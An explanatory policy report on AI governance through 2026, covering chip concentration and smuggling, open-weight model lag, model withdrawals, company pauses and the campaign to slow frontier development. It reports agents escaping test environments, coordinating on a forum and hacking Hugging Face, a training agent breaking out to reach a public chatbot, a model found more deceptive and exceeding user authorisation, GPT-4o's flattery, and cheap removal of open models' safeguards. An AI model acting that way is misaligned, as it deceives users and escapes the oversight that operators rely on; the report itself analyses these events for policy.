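Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. The US government therefore has legal authority over the owners of more than two-thirds of the total. These figures come from company disclosures and analysts' estimates. They don't show who uses the chips, and most frontier developers rent theirs.

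Countries other than the United States and China have the remaining 18%. Stanford HAI put the global total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents (one is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip) and found that it had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. On those figures, these countries have about 3 million H100-equivalents and would have about 10 million a year later, even if their share stayed the same. Growth may now be slower. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

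Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that in 2031 the United States will have just under 70% of the world's AI compute, China about 15%, Europe 5% and other countries 11%. Whether this counts as chips spreading out depends on the purpose of the question. An agreement between the United States and China could cover about four-fifths of the total, and that fraction probably won't change much. But for secret training, Barnett argues, the number of untracked chips matters more than the share, and the number of chips outside both countries is growing quickly.

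### Smuggled and rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022, so smuggling is a good test of whether a government can keep track of chips in high demand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total smuggled in two ways. One starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by the amount each seems to sell. The first method gives 530,000 and the second 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's AI computing power, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

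The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI allows for a detection rate from 10% to 80%. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 is fairly close to Epoch AI's, but both groups borrowed from the same earlier study, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this mismatch consistent with $3 billion of smuggling.

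A three-month training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 32,000 H100s, so 660,000 would be enough for about 20 such runs at once. No single buyer has them all, and some dealers told reporters about orders of 200 or 300 chips, which suggests that many are in small clusters. Still, by Barnett's measure, American officials have already lost track of too many chips.

Chinese officials may know much more, since selling these chips is legal in China. Beijing could probably find many of them if it wanted an agreement to work, but if it wanted to cheat, it would start with a large reserve of chips with no honest sales records.

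Chinese companies have also had the simpler option of renting time on chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres went up across Southeast Asia to serve them. Figures for each country's share of computing power therefore understate what China can use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the study behind the cluster count, makes the same general point that a machine's location doesn't settle who uses it.

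A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. It requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre in the world that will give Chinese companies computing power above a set limit. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that sellers should keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, and that the rule can apply to chips already installed if their use changes. This is much more ambitious than stopping shipments at a border. It depends on companies in many countries keeping honest records, and the rule is too new for anyone to know whether they will.

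### How closely open-weight models follow the frontier

Researchers measure the lag of open-weight models by finding an older closed model with about the same score and comparing release dates. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months, up from about three months in October 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) therefore describes the gap as widening slightly.

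*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found the opposite trend in hacking ability. AISI tested models on 70 short security tasks and on simulated company networks. One network requires 32 steps to take over, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Zhipu, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the networks, it matched a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. Open models released in the first nine months of 2025 had trailed closed models by six to ten months.

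These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests cover different abilities over different periods. Together they put the lag at three to seven months, with no clear trend. They also compare only released models, and a developer may have a better one that it hasn't yet released.

Most people can't run the best open models at home. Their weights take up about a terabyte, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so merely holding them takes

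1,000 ÷ 80 ≈ 13 chips.

Two ordinary AI servers with eight chips each would be enough, and a small company can buy or rent them. Similar performance reaches home computers later, through smaller models. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. That measurement is old for this field, and the true delay may be longer because small models often do better on benchmarks than in real work.

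Restricting chips does little to prevent such releases. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. About 1,900 H100s, or about 0.3% of the central estimate of smuggled chips, could do that in three months. The experiments before the final run would have taken more chips, and serving millions of customers takes more still. Chip controls therefore can't stop Chinese companies from publishing models of this size, but they can limit how many people those companies serve and how close they get to the frontier.

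### The House report on Chinese models

American companies use these models a good deal, though nobody knows exactly how much. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to whichever model a customer picks. In August 2026, open-weight models received 60% of the tokens in OpenRouter's American requests, and most of those models were Chinese. The national share could be lower, because OpenRouter's customers are probably more inclined than most to try different models. It could also be higher, because the data leaves out companies that run downloaded models on their own machines.

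Developers also build new models from downloaded ones. According to longform.social's summary, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) counted more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Seven of the site's ten most downloaded models in November and December 2025 came from Chinese laboratories.

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. All three companies said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times more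 per token than Chinese ones, and a company can adapt an open model to its own data. Anysphere had built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

The chairmen compare this with the spread of telephone network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to deal with, since a developer can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without telling anybody where it came from. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that one of their 12 recommendations is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

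The report makes a stronger case that the models are hard to trace than that they cause harm. Uren calls it "a bit handwavy" about specific risks, because it warns of problems that ordinary tests may miss, which could be true of any AI system. DoorDash already treats its models' output as untrustworthy and checks it. The report also rejects the assumption that Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. It cites an American developer who judged Zhipu's newest open model comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. In October, Epoch AI estimated that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, so the chairmen may be overstating the change. But even seven months is very little time for a hospital to repair its software before criminals get the same tools.

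### Why nobody can recall a released model

A company that has published a model's weights can delete them from its website, but this only prevents new downloads from that site. The copies people already have aren't connected to the company's systems, so it can't switch them off or count them. People have also retrained many of these copies, and a search for the original file wouldn't find the altered versions.

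The developer also can't rely on safeguards. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests before publishing it, but AISI points out that users can often undo that training. The House Homeland Security Committee says removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model costs a few thousand dollars.

A legal ban would reach only some users. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* that a ban in the United States might also violate the constitutional protection of free speech, because the models are already freely available online. He favours rules that discourage government contractors from using them. Such rules could work quite well on companies that care about their reputations. Cursor's makers told the committees that they would look into phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according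 to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. So governments can still reduce dependence on a released model, over months and at some cost, but they can't take it away from criminals.

Permanence is also part of the appeal of downloadable models, because nobody can raise their price, alter them without warning or withdraw them. Researchers can also study them in ways that hosted services don't allow. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

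### Why estimates of algorithmic progress disagree

Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The range is so wide largely because researchers are measuring different things.

A lot depends on which models they compare. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5 has an overall score of 148. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored 147 about six months before, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 a month after that. The margins of error overlap, so the three are about equally capable. But the estimated training compute was 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. The reduction in compute is therefore

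(5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (5.8 × 10²⁴) ≈ 86

for someone who starts from Grok 4, and about 11 for someone who starts from GPT-5. Epoch AI labels both American figures speculative, which adds to the problem. Most of the difference between 86 and 11 has nothing to do with progress over time. It arises because one company used much more compute than another to get a similar result.

The estimates also depend on which ability is measured. The slower ones are generally based on how well a model predicts text, which misses most of what developers add in later rounds of training. Estimates based on benchmark scores include the gains from those rounds, as well as gains from better data. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model that matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer weights. Its developers achieved this largely by selecting and cleaning the training text. Whether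 that counts as a better method depends partly on how "method" is defined.

Some of the apparent progress comes from copying. The House Homeland Security Committee cites federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American frontier models and reproduce their abilities. A model that learns from another model's answers needs less compute, but that smaller figure leaves out the compute the first developer used. The fastest estimates of progress are probably about right for a company that can learn from a leader just ahead of it. If every leading developer stopped, a secret project could still copy the models that existed on that day, but it would have no newer ones to learn from. The slower estimates are therefore the better guide to progress during a worldwide halt, at least until AI systems do most of the research themselves.

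### Training across distant sites

A large training run usually happens in one place because the chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights, and links inside a data centre are far faster than the internet. Researchers have found ways for groups of chips to work separately for longer and exchange less data, so distance is less of an obstacle.

Companies that own several big data centres can already split the training of a frontier model across them. In 2023, Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models in more than one data centre, connected by its own fast network. This does little to weaken control, since each site is enormous and its owner is well known.

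Training over the ordinary internet, on machines that belong to different people, is a more serious challenge to a compute limit. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights in this way, on a trillion tokens. Covenant-72B, from early 2026, had 72 billion weights and about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, it took

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

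That is eight times as much as Prime Intellect's run, but only about a twelfth of Kimi K2.5's and less than a hundredth of GPT-5's. Training over the internet therefore works, but at a scale far below the frontier. Barnett notes that frontier companies and smaller groups are both still publishing research on it, so a limit that relies on it staying difficult could fail within a few years.

### What an inspector could check

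An outside observer can see how big a computer is, even though, as Koonin points out, training a language model can look the same from outside as forecasting the weather. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 32,000 H100s draw roughly 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. Satellite images show the building, its cooling equipment and its power supply, and analysts use these to estimate its capacity. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 1,900 chips that could train Kimi K2.5 in three months draw less than 3 megawatts, and nobody would notice them in satellite images.

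| What an inspector wants to know | Method | State at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the largest data centres are | Satellite images, power supply | Works now |
| Where new chips go | Sales, customs and customer records | Works now, with large gaps |
| How many chips a site holds | Counting them on site | Works where the owner allows it |
| Where a particular chip is | Location reporting built into the chip | Early versions |
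| Whether chips are training a model | Monitoring hardware and software | Prototypes |
| Whether a state has a secret research programme | Interviews, intelligence | No dependable method |
| Whether every copy of a model is gone | None | Unsolved |

Counting chips on site is a simple check, but it can reveal that many are missing. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it catalogued the equipment at the company's sites, according to press reports that Epoch AI quotes. The count couldn't locate the other 50,000, but it gave investigators a place to start. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use, which would make it easier to compare imports with the chips on site. No international body has the right to make these counts, and states may be least willing to allow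 them at military sites.

Progress on the harder checks has been slow. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues wrote that people were already testing some ideas for overseeing compute, but that other ideas still needed basic research. In 2026 Barnett still described the tools for monitoring chips as prototypes and demonstrations. These tools would also have to withstand attack by the states they monitored. Governments could pay for much more of this work without restricting anyone.

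Even perfect monitoring would involve a trade-off between privacy and control. To protect privacy, Sastry and colleagues want to exempt small amounts of computing power from any scheme, which is sensible for ordinary users. But two servers are enough to run a leading open model, so a government that wanted to control how people use such models would have to intrude on the people the exemption protects.

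### Which levers still work

Control over new chips is the strongest lever left, and it is stronger than the smuggling figures suggest. If the world's computing power keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, chips made during the next 12 months will account for

(3.3 − 1) ÷ 3.3 ≈ 70%

of the total at the end of them. Governments that began tracking every new chip today, and never found a single old one, would still know where most of the world's AI computing power was within a year. TSMC has few customers, so the paperwork is manageable. The old chips would still matter for secret projects, and better methods would make them more useful, but they would fall steadily further behind the frontier.

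Developers also keep full control of models whose weights they haven't published, unless someone steals the weights. Governments can order developers to delay or withdraw these models.

Compute thresholds and export controls are weakening. Thresholds become less effective as methods improve, though they would last longer if the leading developers stopped. Export controls still keep Chinese companies short of computing power, but those companies produce models a few months behind the best. Training over the internet could weaken both further, but it has had little effect so far.

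Anyone who wants a model roughly as capable as the best hosted ones of spring 2026 can have one. These models can no longer be recalled, and no law will change that. Policymakers dealing with misuse have to assume that criminals have them too.

Governments can still try to influence the decision to publish the next open model. This gets less attention than chips, perhaps because Western governments have so little say in it. As of August, the White House's voluntary review of frontier models didn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, for its own reasons. If a new ability proves dangerous, governments will probably have about half a year to persuade a handful of developers, most of them in Beijing and Hangzhou, not to release an open model that has it.

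## What governments and companies have stopped, delayed or withdrawn

In 2025 and 2026 governments and companies withdrew or held back several models that were still on their makers' own servers. Some of the withdrawals and delays took effect within a day. Most did not last long, though, and it is much harder to show that they changed the pace of AI development.

### The order that took two models offline

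On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Both have the same underlying abilities, but Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected customers, while Fable had extra safeguards and was on general sale. An American company had warned senior officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anyone who bypassed them could have the model find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them.

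The order applied to foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company had no quick way to separate permitted users from forbidden ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The department had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Officials often send such letters to chipmakers about particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented. Mayer Brown points out that in three opinions issued between 2009 and 2014, the department did not count remote use of cloud software as an export. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it doesn't already have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued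 to overturn the order.

On 26 June the department let Anthropic offer Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, observes that this returned the market to where it had been. But Anthropic promised to let federal officials test its frontier models before release, and agreed to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards.

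The US government could, in practice, take a frontier model away from every customer in the world almost at once, without a new law. The episode is much weaker evidence that it can do this well. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order, as S&P Global (2026) reported. The government didn't publish the order either, so other developers had to guess what kind of flaw would get their own models withdrawn.

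On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Officials had asked it to do so, the German broadcaster DW reported. OpenAI called this a short-term step and expected a wider release within weeks. The request was milder than the order to Anthropic, but governments may find it easier to repeat. Nobody had yet built a product on GPT-5.6, so the delay disrupted customers far less than a withdrawal would have.

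### Rules that governments dropped or postponed

Until June the Trump administration had mostly been removing controls. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind a Biden-era rule that extended export controls to model weights, saying it would have stifled innovation. Republicans in Congress then tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. State attorneys general from both parties opposed the idea, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. Amodei objected that the states would lose their powers before there was any national policy to replace them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take the ban out of Trump's tax bill, which left states able to regulate AI.

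The European Union has moved in both directions. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. At Anthropic's present revenue of $17 billion a quarter, the largest possible fine would be about

4 × $17 billion × 3% ≈ $2 billion.

These powers have a firmer legal basis than the Commerce Department's letter because they come from the AI Act, which legislators debated for three years. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

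The Commission has also been slow to use its new powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that it planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, European officials cannot punish a company for damage a model does before it goes on sale.

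### Withdrawing a model that people depend on

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and users noticed that it flattered them and praised obviously bad ideas. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later. It explained that it had given too much weight to users' short-term approval when training the update. The repair was easy because customers got back a product they already knew.

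Retiring the model altogether was harder. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend or a partner. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people, and some of them protested again.

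By that time several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to a relative's suicide. Users' unusually strong attachment to the model was therefore a reason to withdraw it as well as to keep it. The protests delayed its retirement by six months but didn't prevent it.

Businesses depend on models less emotionally, and most can move to a competing model if they have time to test it and adjust their products. Developers therefore usually announce a retirement well in advance, but the June order gave Anthropic's customers no notice. A government that expects to withdraw models again could reduce the disruption by requiring organizations such as hospitals and banks to keep a tested substitute ready.

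### Models that companies held back

In September 2026, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most powerful models, and stopped them from using tools, until it had added more precautions. The suspension followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training that was supposed to work offline exploited a weakness in the network's address system and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software sent an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

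Eight days after the incident, OpenAI cancelled the October release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in tests the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor and had sometimes gone beyond what its users had authorised. No government ordered either step. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November, so the cancellation affected which model customers got more than how long they waited.

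Anthropic intervened earlier, by moving the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted to protect its weights better against theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how closely it acts on its makers' intentions. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

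Outsiders can't check the delay directly. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post by a sceptical programmer, notes that Anthropic is the only source for both the old date and the new one, and that it kept releasing products in the meantime. The programmer still believes that something was delayed. When Anthropic applied to sell shares in October, it told investors that it had delayed pretraining a model by more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That is decent evidence for the delay, but little evidence of how well the company used the time.

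Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the delay's length, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. The postponement is much shorter than the delay because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime, so they will have better methods when pretraining begins than they had in November.

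A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new model. Anthropic has said that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones. Lifland expects that, if Anthropic kept doing this, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, generously assuming that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

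All these estimates come from a group that expects AI to take over AI research soon, and they are very uncertain. If progress depends more on large training runs than the group assumes, postponing a run would matter more. Anthropic also hoped to prevent the theft of its weights, which would be irreversible, so the six weeks might be worthwhile even if the next model arrived almost on time.

### The campaign to "pace the frontier"

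People inside the companies had been asking for stronger measures since the summer. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter from employees, argued that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. Fist and Khan reported that by August more than 1,300 employees had signed the letter and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

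The signatories chose the word "pacing" partly because it commits people to less than "pause" does. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given country or anywhere in the world build AI above a certain level of ability.

In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused his employer and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. People viewed his post more than 172 million times, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian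 ones.

Amodei believed that an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the danger, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He acknowledged that companies would need the government's help with the second step, because some coordination between competitors raises legal problems. Altman agreed within hours. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis also gave their support.

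The White House offered something much weaker. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord, which Trump called morally binding. Each company would monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the signatories accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps" later, and that Trump had promised the same day never to stifle the technology.

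The accord has no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. The companies already had safety teams and some board oversight, and they already commissioned outside evaluations. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* therefore concludes that the signatories agreed to less than any of them had publicly demanded. The accord might still be useful if the auditors publish their findings, because outsiders could then check claims such as Anthropic's about its own delay.

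In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to require risk assessments, independent tests and resident evaluators, to impose the waiting period, and to let the government block training runs or releases that are too dangerous. Hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, argued for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) points out that Congress had passed no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

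Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's proposals but doubts they would be strong enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he argues that a company could easily write a risk report that meets the legal requirements and reveals nothing useful. He also thinks the need to protect trade secrets has kept the companies from fully honoring their promise to treat evaluators like employees. That need is a practical difficulty rather than a sign of bad faith, but it would affect government inspectors too.

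Other critics want Congress to go much further. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might overtake the United States. Representative Greg Casar replied that the country must ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and pointed to the bill he and Bernie Sanders had introduced, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Lifland agrees with Amodei about evaluators and testing. But he thinks learning how to make superintelligence safe will take many years, and the American lead over China is far shorter than that.

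### Who opposed a slowdown, and why

Trump called the warnings of catastrophe a hoax. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the industry could regulate itself and that hurried rules would make the United States lose the race with China. JD Vance, the vice president, argued more convincingly that companies could simply stop if they believed they were building Frankenstein's monster. OpenAI and Anthropic have since shown that he was partly right. Each stopped something in the autumn without being forced to, but only for weeks. A company that stopped for much longer would lose customers and staff to rivals that carried on, unless a law applied to all of them.

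The industry is also divided. In September, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the danger of runaway AI. Both companies have commercial reasons for that view, since Nvidia sells most of the chips that a slowdown might leave idle and Meta is behind the leaders. Anthropic and OpenAI may have commercial reasons for their views too.

David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House and now helps lead the president's science council, accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Sacks argues that large companies can absorb the fixed cost of tests and audits, while start-ups with many small custom models can't. He also compares Amodei's plan for pre-release tests to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicts that China would win while companies waited, according to Freedom Bunker's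 *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic.

Fixed compliance costs do burden small companies more than large ones. If compliance cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with sales of $100 million would spend half of its revenue. But Amodei's proposals concern frontier models, which very few start-ups train. Sacks's objection is strongest against a law that also covers small models, and some safety advocates do want such a law because they worry about downloadable models.

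Suspicions of regulatory capture also fit some rules better than others. A law that copied the September accord would suit the companies that signed the accord, because they could comply on the first day. The 60-to-90-day wait fits the suspicion less well, since it would most disadvantage whichever company had the best model for doing research. Amodei also wrote in November that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that compliance shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Both would be odd requests from a company that only wanted protection, though the wording Anthropic's lobbyists accept in a bill will be better evidence of its aims than an essay.

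Many people in Washington were suspicious of the companies well before the second essay. In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that people in the capital were losing patience with AI leaders and that these leaders were becoming a serious political liability. The timing of the November essay added to the suspicion, because Anthropic had first sold shares to the public only 11 days earlier.

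### Rivalry with China

Nearly everyone in this dispute mentions China, but they draw different conclusions. Trump and Johnson see competition with China as a reason not to slow down at all. Amodei thinks the American lead is large enough to give up some of it for safety, provided that the United States also restricts China's access to chips. He estimates that American models are six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept going at full speed, a six-week delay would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead, or an eighth of a 12-month one. It might use up less, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models.

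Amodei wants China to join an agreement eventually, but in the meantime he supports three bills to tighten controls on American technology, including one that would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad. He hasn't resolved the tension between these positions. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the state-run Global Times described Amodei's first essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. A Chinese official who reads that the United States will slow down only after securing its lead has little reason to see the offer differently.

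Beijing doesn't oppose international rules in principle. China's foreign minister said in the summer that his government was speeding up plans for a global AI cooperation organisation, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. But each government would rather join a body that it designed itself. One reason Lifland wants an early American pause is to show China that the United States is serious. A pause would be more convincing than an essay because it would require a greater sacrifice. It is also the policy Trump's supporters fear, since nobody could be sure how China would respond.

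### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reported that their victories, along with growing public worry about AI, had made safety legislation more likely. In September, House Democrats had demanded that Congress cancel a recess to pass AI rules. Some Republicans are also interested, including Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, who has proposed making companies build a "kill switch" into their models.

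Any bill will still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. He has already used government power over AI more forcefully than any of his predecessors, so he evidently doesn't object to all intervention, but he may well prefer to keep that power himself. Congress could offer him a law that leaves the executive wide discretion, but that would repeat the main fault of the June order, which nobody outside the government could predict or check.

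The first test of Amodei's proposals will come before the end of the year, when lawmakers have to pass defence legislation. At the end of November, they were negotiating over whether to include the chip-export bills in it. Those bills are easier to pass than his other proposals because lawmakers who want to beat China and lawmakers who want to slow AI down can both vote for them.

### Whether governments act only after a crisis

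Many people expect governments to control AI only after a disaster. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face has come closest to testing that expectation. Agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from an environment meant to be sealed, coordinated with one another on an abandoned internet forum, and hacked Hugging Face. Commentators compared the incident to the first weeks of Covid-19 and called it a warning shot.

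The break-in changed the debate more than years of argument about human extinction had. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* suggests this was because the break-in gave two groups something concrete to worry about. By August, many Americans were already angry about data centres in their communities, and many on the left who had distrusted AI safety researchers were starting to agree with them. If this explanation is right, the same event a year earlier might have had much less effect.

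Some responses to the break-in came quickly. Amodei cited it when he called for a slowdown. The White House accord asks companies to make sure their models don't hack other systems. On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, disclosed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over how they contain their models and report incidents. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. But Congress passed nothing, and Trump continued to oppose new restrictions.

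A warning event is therefore not enough to produce a law, at least when the damage is limited and the victim recovers. Governments have also intervened without one. The Commerce Department withdrew Fable and Mythos a month before the break-in because of a report about what someone might do with them. European legislators passed the AI Act in 2024, before AI agents could do anything like it.

Governments would probably go much further after a disaster that killed people. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already, with almost no preparation, require American companies to slow down, and the speed of the June order supports this. But officials in an emergency would have little time to decide which models to stop, how to exempt the hospitals that use them, or what a company must do before its model can be used again. In June, when nobody had been hurt, they took 19 days to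 settle such questions for a single company.

Experts can respond faster when they agree on what has gone wrong. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to last for decades. The attack needs far too much computing power to be practical, VandeHei and Allen report, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they set up an emergency review group before anyone had broken a real code. They already knew how to replace a weak standard.

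## Which parts of the question need technical knowledge

Cryptographers could respond to Anthropic's discovery largely among themselves because the problem was nearly all mathematics. Disputes over AI policy usually mix technical questions with forecasts, guesses about how companies will behave, and disagreements about what matters. Someone who can't follow the technical part may still be able to judge the rest. Breaking a single proposal into its parts can show how much a non-expert can judge.

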